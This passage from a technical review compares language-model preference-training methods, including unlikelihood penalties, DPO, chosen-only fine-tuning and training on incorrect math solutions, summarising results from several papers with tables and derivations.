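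On personal information, by contrast, unlikelihood did no measurable harm to performance. It matched ordinary pre-training on LAMBADA and had the highest GLUE average, although the differences were within the margin of error. It also changed the model's behaviour very little.

For code, Korbak and colleagues used HumanEval, which checks whether programs written by the model pass a set of tests. Unlikelihood had the lowest scores. With 100 attempts per problem, only filtering matched ordinary pre-training. A strong penalty does not explain unlikelihood's low scores, because after trying several settings they gave the penalty a weight of only 0.01 on code, compared with 1 on the other two tasks. At that weight, training mostly skips the badly formatted lines, so the model learns little about what they contain.

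Filtering had drawbacks too. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3, or for code a related OpenAI model. By this measure, filtering lost the most on personal information and code style. However, the measure favours models that resemble one trained to imitate all its data. A model that avoids names will give a lower probability to GPT-3's text, which contains many names, but it isn't necessarily less able. Filtering's good HumanEval result suggests that the KL divergence overstated its loss on code.

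Labelling was the best method overall. It lets the model learn from bad text without making that text unlikely in every context, and the "good" marker then steers the model away from it. It was also the only method that no single alternative beat on both bad text and KL divergence in any of the three tasks.

Preference training usually starts from a finished model, so Korbak and colleagues also ran a test closer to normal practice. They took ordinary models that had seen 50 or 90 per cent of the data and trained them on the rest with each method. None of these models avoided bad text as well as one that had used labelling from the start. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the score was 0.0013 with labelling throughout and 0.0018 for the best model that switched halfway. Even the shorter second stage used a tenth of the training data, far more than preference training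 normally uses.

### Negated NLL on preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues tested the negated NLL loss in the DPO paper, as a baseline they called "Unlikelihood". They first used it on film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier marked the more positive of two continuations as chosen. The classifier also provided the true reward, so they could plot how positive the reviews became against how far each model had moved from the reference model. They tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model.

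*Direct Preference Optimization* leaves the plain penalty out of its later experiments on summarisation and dialogue because the output was mostly meaningless. In one example, the summary of a forum post consists of "girl" followed by dozens of repetitions of "when". The text was generated by random sampling, so even if "when" had a probability of 0.9 at each step, a run of fifty would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The model must have put nearly all its probability on a single word, as the squeezing effect predicts for a penalty that stays at full strength.

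Rafailov and colleagues cite the broken summaries as evidence that DPO needs its fading factor, which the baseline lacks. The evidence is thin, since they give only two samples and a general remark, and do not count the failures or report the penalty weight used for the samples.

The source of the responses may also help explain why the baseline was good enough to include for film reviews but not for summaries. The film-review pairs came from the model that Rafailov and colleagues then trained, so the rejected responses were on-policy at the start. The summaries came from a different model with similar training, and the dialogue responses from an unknown one. Responses from another model may be less likely under the trained model, and penalising unlikely responses produces more squeezing. But summaries and dialogue are also harder tasks, and no experiment in the paper separates the two explanations.

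Korbak's unlikelihood models did not collapse in this way, despite training with the penalty on billions of tokens. Their samples repeated words slightly more often than the ordinary model's samples did, but used about the same variety of words overall.

### Penalising only the faulted words

If much of the harm comes from penalising good words, a trainer could first identify the bad ones. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, did this using written judgements. Their method, contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), takes a response and a criticism of it, such as a note that the answer is not capitalised. It computes each token's probability twice, once after the real criticism and once after false praise. If a token is much more likely after the criticism, CUT treats it as faulty.

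In the CUT paper's example, the response is "a former American football player". The token "a" has a probability of 0.82 after the criticism about capital letters and 0.03 after the praise, while the probabilities of the other tokens change much less. CUT then applies the unlikelihood loss to "a" and the NLL loss to the rest. A second part of the loss trains the model to produce the flawed response when given the criticism, which resembles labelling.

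Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows results for a chat-trained version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and the summarisation score measures overlap with reference summaries.

| Training | TruthfulQA | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 45.4 | 23.4 |
| Full method | 52.6 | 40.1 |
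| Without the penalty or the NLL on unfaulted tokens | 39.0 | 37.5 |
| Penalty on every token of a faulted response | Did not converge | Did not converge |

The last row is the most relevant to preference pairs, which usually don't show where the fault in a response lies. The unlikelihood loss has a minimum and its push fades, but training still failed when the loss covered whole responses. This agrees with Welleck and colleagues' finding that penalising a random 90 per cent of tokens removed the benefit under greedy decoding. Training did not fail for Li's dialogue model, even though the penalty applied to every token. One possible reason is that the model was also learning from many good replies, whereas the TruthfulQA training data contained no satisfactory responses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the summarisation data did include some.

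With 1,317 ready-made examples, the full CUT method raised the chat model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 81.1 to 90.7 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Xu and colleagues also had the model use the criticism to revise the dataset's responses, which it had not written itself. Training the model to imitate the revisions gave a win rate of 79.3 per cent, and DPO with the revision as chosen and the original as rejected gave 83.2. CUT had direct access to the criticism during training, so its higher win rate may be due as much to better information as to a better loss. The ablations also lack a run that ignores the faulted tokens, so they do not show whether penalising those tokens works better.

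In a further experiment, GPT-4 criticised the model's own responses, and the model trained on those criticisms. After the first round of this on-policy training, the model had a win rate of 89.8 per cent, against 90.7 with the ready-made data, and a lower TruthfulQA score, though it had trained on fewer examples. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the first round as better. The win rate reached 91.7 after four rounds and fell to 90.7 in the fifth.

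### Unlikelihood under another name

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed a loss for preference pairs that needs no reference model. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) adds the following term to the usual NLL loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p^+}{1-p^+}\right) - \log\sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{p^-}{1-p^-}\right),$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The function $\sigma$ undoes the log-odds inside the brackets, since

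$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}} = p, \qquad \sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = 1-p.$$

The term therefore equals $-\log p^+ - \log(1-p^-)$, which is NLL on the chosen response plus the unlikelihood loss on the rejected one.

As written, the formula uses the probability of the whole response, which is usually so small that the unlikelihood term is practically zero from the start of training. Unless the trainer normalises for length or penalises each token separately, the method amounts to training on only the chosen responses, with a larger weight.

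Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that their loss pushes on both responses in a balanced way. They differentiate it with respect to the two probabilities, which gives $-1/p^+$ and $1/(1-p^-)$, and note that these become equal in size as $p^+$ approaches one and $p^-$ approaches zero. But a long response never gets near a probability of one. They also overlook that training acts on logits, an omission shared by the similar analyses of DPO, and the push on the logits of a long rejected response is vanishingly small.

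The ASFT paper reports that ASFT beat supervised fine-tuning by 48 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and also beat DPO and several of its variants. If its researchers computed the loss exactly as written, the penalty cannot have produced these gains. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), an independent retest, found that single-stage ASFT did worse than methods such as DPO that follow a separate stage of supervised training. ASFT caught up with DPO only once it had such a stage and an adjustable parameter for the strength of the preference loss.

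## Experiments comparing chosen-only training with preference training

A researcher can measure what rejected responses add in general instruction following by training two copies of a model on the same pairs, one of them without the rejected responses.

### Preferred-FT in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues included chosen-only training as a baseline called Preferred-FT. For summarisation, they started from a version of GPT-J already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time, while Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the starting model.

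Imitating the chosen summaries could improve the model only a little in this experiment. The summaries came from a model much like the starting one, so each was the better of two that the starting model could have written. If the judge is consistent, the better of two samples beats a third sample two times in three. Even perfect imitation would therefore produce a model that beats the starting model in only two thirds of comparisons, and noisy human judgements lower that figure.

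For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies, which gave a model they called Preferred-FT, and then trained that model with DPO. Of the methods that take little compute, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the test data. Sampling 128 replies from Preferred-FT and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest worked about as well, so Preferred-FT could already write replies of this quality, but only rarely.

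The DPO model for dialogue went through two stages of training and the baseline only the first, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. The methods also differ in their reference model and in the size of their updates, so they need different learning rates. A poorly chosen rate for either method can change which one performs better. The source of the responses also matters because it affects how likely they are under the starting model.

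### When good responses are unlikely

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call any part of an update that lowers a response's probability a "negative gradient". They first studied it in small bandit problems, in which a model picks an output and receives a reward with no further consequences. Each output was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward was the average of the tokens' scores. In one version the best tokens were unlikely under the starting model, and in the other they were close to the most likely ones.

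One paper's methods included imitating only the best of several sampled outputs. A second run of this method added a penalty on worse outputs, similar to the unlikelihood loss. Comparing the two runs comes close to isolating the penalty's effect, because the imitation term stays the same. The penalty raised the reward considerably in both versions of the problem and brought the method close to IPO, a variant of DPO.

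IPO beat the best imitation method by less when the good tokens were already likely. In a simpler problem, where outputs were one token long and the good tokens were likely, imitating the best sample beat IPO.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models on artificial preferences about length:

| Preferred response | Good responses under the starting model | DPO against chosen-only training |
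|---|---|---|
| The shorter one | Unlikely | DPO much better |
| The one closer to average length | Likely | About equal |
| The shorter one, with mostly very short responses in the data | Unlikely | DPO much better |

DPO is particularly well suited to the preference for short responses because it can train a model to produce responses shorter than any in the data, whereas chosen-only training can at best match the lengths of the chosen responses.

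In the full-scale runs, Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference methods, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. On both datasets, DPO raised the score from a separate reward model more than chosen-only training did. Tajwar and colleagues point out that preference labels usually favour much longer responses than people tend to write, which would make high-scoring responses unlikely under the starting model. This fits their account, but it also means that some of DPO's lead may come from longer answers rather than better ones.

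Tajwar and colleagues also found that chosen-only training made both chosen and rejected responses more likely in the two runs. DPO made both less likely for Pythia-1.4B, while for Mistral-7B it made the chosen ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute this difference between the runs to Mistral's greater capacity and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, such as a GPT-4 response with a GPT-3.5 response. DPO scored higher than chosen-only training even in the Pythia run, although it made the chosen responses less likely there. In a bandit problem with few prompts, IPO could raise the probability of the chosen outputs and lower that of the rejected ones, but with many prompts both probabilities fell and other outputs became more likely.

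### Covering good responses or concentrating on some

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by contrasting two ways of moving a model's distribution $p$ towards a target distribution $q$. Imitating samples from $q$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to any response that is likely under $q$. They call this "mode-covering". Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples minimises a version of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which penalises the model for producing responses that are unlikely under $q$. The model can keep this penalty low by concentrating its probability on a few good responses, which they call "mode-seeking".

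If each response has its own independent logit, one step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i^{\text{cover}} = \eta\,(q_i-p_i), \qquad \Delta z_i^{\text{seek}} = \eta\,p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

The factor $p_i$ in the mode-seeking step favours responses that the model already writes. Suppose the model has two correct ways to answer the clips problem and one wrong one. With a step size of 1, the formulas give:

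| | "She sold 72 clips" | "The answer is 72" | "The answer is 96" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| After a mode-covering step | 0.437 | 0.093 | 0.470 |
| After a mode-seeking step | 0.518 | 0.067 | 0.415 |

The mode-covering step gives more probability to the rare correct answer, while the mode-seeking step gives more to the common correct answer and less to the wrong one. Both would eventually reach the target, but the difference matters because training usually stops long before then.

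DPO on a fixed dataset does not minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so Tajwar and colleagues need a separate argument for it. Their argument relies on the squeezing effect, which helps if the model's most likely output is good but does harm if that output is bad, such as "The answer is 96".

They also prove that a penalty can raise the chosen response's probability further than imitation alone, provided that the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses do not point in similar directions on average. Likelihood displacement occurs when those gradients point in very similar directions, so the proof does not cover it.

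### Learning from weak responses

Imitation depends on having good responses to imitate. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can improve from pairs in which the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes. They removed the responses of strong models from UltraFeedback, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. In another experiment, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses as chosen and those of a smaller 3B Llama model as rejected.

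| Model and training pairs | Before | Chosen-only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responses from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, responses from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Chosen-only training lowered the models' average score over eight benchmarks every time, while DPO raised it slightly. When the 8B model was trained on the weak UltraFeedback pairs, DPO scored 8.4 points higher than chosen-only training. Only 0.6 of those points came from DPO improving the model, and most of the difference arose because chosen-only training made the model worse by having it imitate weaker models.

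When Geng and colleagues reversed the last set of pairs, making the 3B model's responses the chosen ones, DPO lowered the average to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on which response they penalised rather than on DPO training in general.

A more artificial test isolates the rejected response better. Geng and colleagues counted the bold headings in each response and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with a fixed number of them:

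| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Chosen-only, 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

The two DPO runs with three headings in the chosen response use the same loss and reference model and differ only in the rejected response. Removing one heading from the rejected response raised the model's output from about 6 headings to 81, far more than the three in the chosen responses. The model learned to prefer more headings and ended up turning nearly every word into one.

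A result from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain how DPO can go beyond its chosen responses. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The formula depends on the two distributions only through their ratio, which a small $\beta$ raises to a high power. Suppose a model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, while the models that produced the chosen and rejected responses solve it 70 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. Perfect imitation of the chosen responses would lower the success rate to 70 per cent. If there is only one possible right answer and one possible wrong answer, the formula gives a success rate of 86 per cent for $\beta = 1$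 and 99.7 per cent for $\beta = 0.1$.

This assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so real gains are much smaller. It also requires the two generating models to differ on the problem itself, because if both always give the same wrong answer, the ratio contains no information about the right one.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student model improves when trained to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The proof requires that the difference between the teachers' errors not be too closely aligned with the student's errors. In models with many parameters, this condition holds for most choices of teachers, but the student can still learn the teachers' mistakes if it is trained for too long.

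### Weak pairs at full scale

Geng and colleagues also tested weak pairs on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with supervised training but no preference training. They took chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, gave 63.0.

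The 3B model had an average of 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model being trained. The 1.5B model had an average of 45.8, yet DPO with its responses as the chosen ones still brought the trained model's average to 59.3. Geng and colleagues also ran chosen-only training on the responses of each Qwen model. This helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and even the 72B model's responses gave a smaller gain than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. They caution that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong responses, so further imitation may have less to add.

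The reference model is unlikely to explain the gains, because the weak pairs also worked with SimPO, a preference loss that doesn't use one.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average difference between the two models' ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs from the 72B model and either the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before training. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing responses that were much better than the model's own.

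The developers of OLMo 3, an open family of language models, used the same idea for their preference stage. Each pair in the dataset for their 7B reasoning model contrasts a thinking trace (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B. The developers of Instella-MoE reused this dataset. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), such pairs remain informative even when training the model to imitate the chosen traces further would no longer help.

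The earlier training described in *Olmo 3* (2025) makes this plausible. The model had already been trained on thinking traces and instruction data before supervised fine-tuning, so more imitation would repeat the same kind of data.

In the Instella developers' first attempt with the dataset, their model was less accurate after DPO than it had been after supervised training. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The same recipe did not cause this drop in an ordinary dense model. After the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, DPO improved the quality of responses and preserved reasoning. A drop in accuracy after DPO can therefore come from a training setting unrelated to the rejected responses.

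### The quality of the chosen responses

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses mostly determines DPO's result and that the rejected responses matter much less. This seems to contradict Geng and colleagues' conclusion. Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained on different combinations of them.

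The table shows their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers to general requests. MMLU tests knowledge, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions. All four trained models learned from the same best responses, but the models in the last three columns were trained with different rejected responses.

| Benchmark | Before | Chosen-only | DPO over the model's own samples | DPO over second-best | DPO over worst |
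|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 36.5 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Chosen-only training provides almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 but none on MMLU or IFEval, where DPO against the worst responses gains about three points each. The rejected responses therefore add little to the judge's ratings and more to the other benchmarks. Chosen-only training and DPO also differ in their loss and reference model, but the last two columns differ only in the rejected responses. There, rejecting the worst response instead of the second-best raised every score, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Scores did not change steadily across the two tiers in between, and on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts the same change raised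 no score by more than 1.3 points.

Pan and colleagues emphasise how close chosen-only training comes to DPO over the model's own samples. They prove that the two are nearly equivalent for small $\beta$, apart from a term that keeps the model near the reference. The reason lies in the softmax gradient. Penalising output $y$ lowers logit $i$ by an amount proportional to $\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i$. If the rejected outputs are random samples from the current model, the average push is

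$$\sum_y p_y\left(\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i\right)=p_i-p_i=0.$$

Penalising good and bad samples alike in this way has no effect on average. We can infer little from this about ordinary preference data, where a judge picks the worse response and the updates do not cancel out.

Pan and colleagues also varied the chosen responses. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one from second-worst to best, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. This change also widened the quality gap between the two responses, so they ran further tests to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

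Much of the disagreement with Geng and colleagues comes from the choice of benchmarks. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where answers resembling the best responses score well. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, most of which have correct answers. In the comparison where the gap between chosen and rejected responses was large and nearly constant, better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7 points, but raised MMLU and IFEval by only about 3 points each and GSM8K by less than 1.

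The range of quality tested also matters, since Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helps until they match the model's own level and adds little after that. If the poorer chosen responses used by Pan and colleagues were below that level, both groups would expect a clear gain from improving them. The two groups' results on the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses are also compatible, since widening the gap helps only up to a limit.

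Chosen-only training is therefore a strong option when the chosen responses are better than the model's own. When they were no better, models in these experiments improved only if training also contrasted the chosen responses with worse ones.

The source of the rejected responses may matter more than their quality. Pan and colleagues mixed 10 per cent of on-policy rejected responses into one dataset, while the average quality of the chosen responses stayed the same. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than when they made the off-policy rejected responses better or worse. The GSM8K score also rose, from 80.8 to 82.2, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Tajwar and colleagues likewise found that when good responses were unlikely under the starting model, combining on-policy data with the penalty worked better than using either alone.

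### Differences in style

If a model learns from the contrast in each pair, it will also learn any irrelevant difference that occurs often enough. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this can happen when all chosen responses come from one model and all rejected ones from another. If the two models use a feature such as headings with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

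$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model, which supplies the chosen responses, uses headings in 80 per cent of them and answers correctly in 70 per cent, while the smaller model uses headings in 30 per cent and answers correctly in 60 per cent. Guessing from headings would then pick the chosen response 75 per cent of the time, and guessing from correctness only 55 per cent. If the two features had independent logits, DPO's first push towards headings would be five times as strong as its push towards correct answers, and more data from the same two models would not change that ratio.

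Curci and colleagues used prompts from the OLMo 2 preference dataset to test single-pair data, in which the responses come from a single pair of models. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original dataset, which has responses from many models and uses an AI judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on single-pair data lowered that score by 0.1 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original dataset. Models trained with DPO learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more accurately on the single-pair data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match.

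In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the original dataset. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the OLMo pairs showed no such bias and still performed badly. On mathematics prompts, a classifier given only formatting separated one OLMo pair's responses fairly well and another pair's perfectly.

Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and used benchmark results to decide which model's response to mark as chosen. The new data improved the average for three of the four models they trained. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain from DPO rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. This supports their explanation, but the new data also changed the quality of the responses and the rule for choosing between them.

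These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained a 7B OLMo model on responses from a single pair of Qwen models and matched the results of the OLMo 2 preference data. The two groups used different generating models, trained models and benchmarks, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Curci and colleagues compare kinds of preference data, so their results do not favour chosen-only training over DPO. They do show that a model can learn the wrong thing from a rejected response even when the chosen response is better.

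Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used a likelihood-ratio model called Likra on multiple-choice questions to control the number and influence of wrong answers. During a critical phase of training, each example improved Likra much more than it improved a model trained only on correct answers. The most useful negative examples were near misses, which are plausible but wrong. Training on correct answers alone did not make these answers much less likely.

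In preference pairs, a near miss is a rejected response that shares the chosen one's style and format but contains an error, such as the solution that doubles 48 instead of halving it. The second-best responses that Pan and colleagues rejected are different, because many of them may have contained no error. Hamdan and Yuret used multiple-choice tests, which only require the model to rank existing answers, so their results do not show whether penalising near misses improves what a model writes.

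## Experiments with incorrect answers in mathematics and code

A program can label a response correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with an answer key in mathematics, or by running its code against tests in programming. The label doesn't depend on anyone's preferences or on the other response in the pair. Most of the detailed experiments on incorrect answers use mathematics.

A preference label is relative, so a response rejected in one pair may be better than the chosen response in another. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out a similar problem with reward models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Trainers often subtract the batch average from each score, so the same response can count as good in a weak batch and bad in a strong one. When a checker grades the answers, a wrong answer counts as wrong in every batch. Researchers can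 therefore train one model on correct responses, another on incorrect ones and a third on both to see what each kind contributes.

These results may not apply to matters of taste. A model loses nothing useful if it stops answering 144 to the clips problem, but most rejected poems are acceptable, and penalising them discourages text that the model should be able to write. A mathematics checker also tests only the final answer, so it can reject a solution with a single mistake and accept one that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

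### The step at which a solution goes wrong

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems from high-school competitions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on the solutions, then looked for ways the models could learn more from the same problems.

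| Training | Rejected text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the large models' solutions | None | Baseline |
| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | None | Like doubling the number of problems |
| Standard DPO | A whole incorrect solution | No better than the baseline |
| Per-step DPO | An incorrect solution, cut off where it goes wrong | Like having eight times as many problems |

The eightfold figure refers to the number of problems, and the gain in accuracy is smaller. Setlur and colleagues estimated that the baseline's error rate falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. By these formulas, eight times as many problems would remove 27 per cent of the errors on GSM8K and 10 per cent on MATH. The eightfold figure also excludes the computation needed to find the mistakes.

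Setlur and colleagues looked for the mistake in a solution by having the model complete each partial solution several times and checking the answers. They estimated the chance that at least one of five completions would be correct, and cut the solution off after the first step at which this chance was lowest, which they call the "first pit". In the clips problem, suppose that the chance is 0.80 after the sentence about April, 0.05 after "She sold twice as many in May", and still 0.05 after "48 × 2 = 96". A step's advantage is the change in this chance from the previous step, so it is −0.75 for the sentence with "twice" and 0 for the arithmetic, which is correct. Per-step DPO ends the rejected text after the sentence with "twice", while standard DPO penalises the arithmetic too.

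The two versions of DPO use the same loss, so the difference in results comes mainly from where the rejected text ends. Neither adds the NLL term on the chosen solution that Pang and colleagues used. Per-step DPO still penalises the correct steps before the mistake. Setlur and colleagues also analyse an ideal version, in which both responses share every step before the mistake and the penalties on those steps cancel. They prove that, if the chosen next step is sampled according to its advantage, DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage.

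Solutions with correct answers can also contain bad steps. When Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and added more of the model's own correct solutions, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They suspected that the cause was steps that were wrong or irrelevant but had not prevented a correct answer. To test this, they inserted such steps into correct solutions, and a model trained on the result did worse than the model that had generated the steps. Imitation reinforces these steps because the final answer is correct. Sampling completions from such a step can expose it, because many of them fail.

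Models can also learn a lot from solutions with wrong answers. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) compared models trained to imitate correct solutions with models trained to imitate incorrect ones. Training Qwen2.5-3B on correct solutions to general reasoning problems raised its average score on such problems from 24.1 to 54.4, while training it on incorrect solutions raised the score to 52.1.

### Training on incorrect answers alone

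Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from penalties alone. For each of 7,500 MATH problems, they sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained. Correct-only training used just the correct responses and made them more likely, while incorrect-only training used just the incorrect ones and made them less likely.

They compared these with two reinforcement-learning methods that use both kinds of response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and limits how far each update can go.

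Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ independent responses is correct. To estimate it, they sampled $n$ responses per problem, counted the number of correct ones, $c$, and averaged the following over all problems:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ are all incorrect. The measure is ordinary accuracy when $k=1$, and the share of problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is large. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest scores 50 per cent at every $k$, while one that solves every problem 2 per cent of the time scores 2 per cent at $k=1$ and over 99 per cent at $k=256$.

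| Training | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=256 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=256 | AMC23, k=1 | AMC23, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
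| Both, with correct responses at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

At $k=1$, incorrect-only training did about as well as the methods that reward correct answers. At $k=256$, correct-only training fell below the untrained model on all three benchmarks, and on MATH it was already behind at $k=4$. Incorrect-only training matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23 and beat it on AIME 2025.

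The AIME result is weak evidence because the test has 30 problems and the lead is two problems. Zhu and colleagues sampled exactly 256 responses per problem, so at $k=256$ the formula gives 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise, with no averaging. The drop on MATH from correct-only training is more reliable because MATH has many more problems.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, so that it did not reason at length before answering. Incorrect-only training brought its MATH accuracy to 94.0 per cent and GRPO to 93.9, close to the 94.5 it achieves with thinking on. Correct-only training did not improve it. The penalties brought out an ability the model already had, and the researchers likewise conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows. If a model has almost no chance of finding a correct solution, penalising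 its wrong answers mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

They also tracked entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. Entropy fell quickly in correct-only training, stayed near its starting level in incorrect-only training and ended between the two with PPO and GRPO. *EAPO* (2026) found a similar contrast when training Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, so the pattern is not limited to mathematics. In that experiment, incorrect-only training also made responses longer, while correct-only training made them shorter. Higher entropy does not mean better answers, particularly where no checker can confirm that the alternatives are good.

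Performance began to decline after hundreds of updates when the model was trained only on incorrect responses, but not when training also rewarded correct responses at one-tenth weight. Zhu and colleagues worked only with Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and they leave open whether the results would hold for other models.

### Why the penalties did not squeeze probability

The incorrect-only result may seem to contradict the squeezing effect. *AGPO* (2026) writes the weighted objective of Zhu and colleagues in terms of log-probabilities, and its term for incorrect responses is the negated NLL loss. In the DPO paper, a loss of this kind produced mostly meaningless text.

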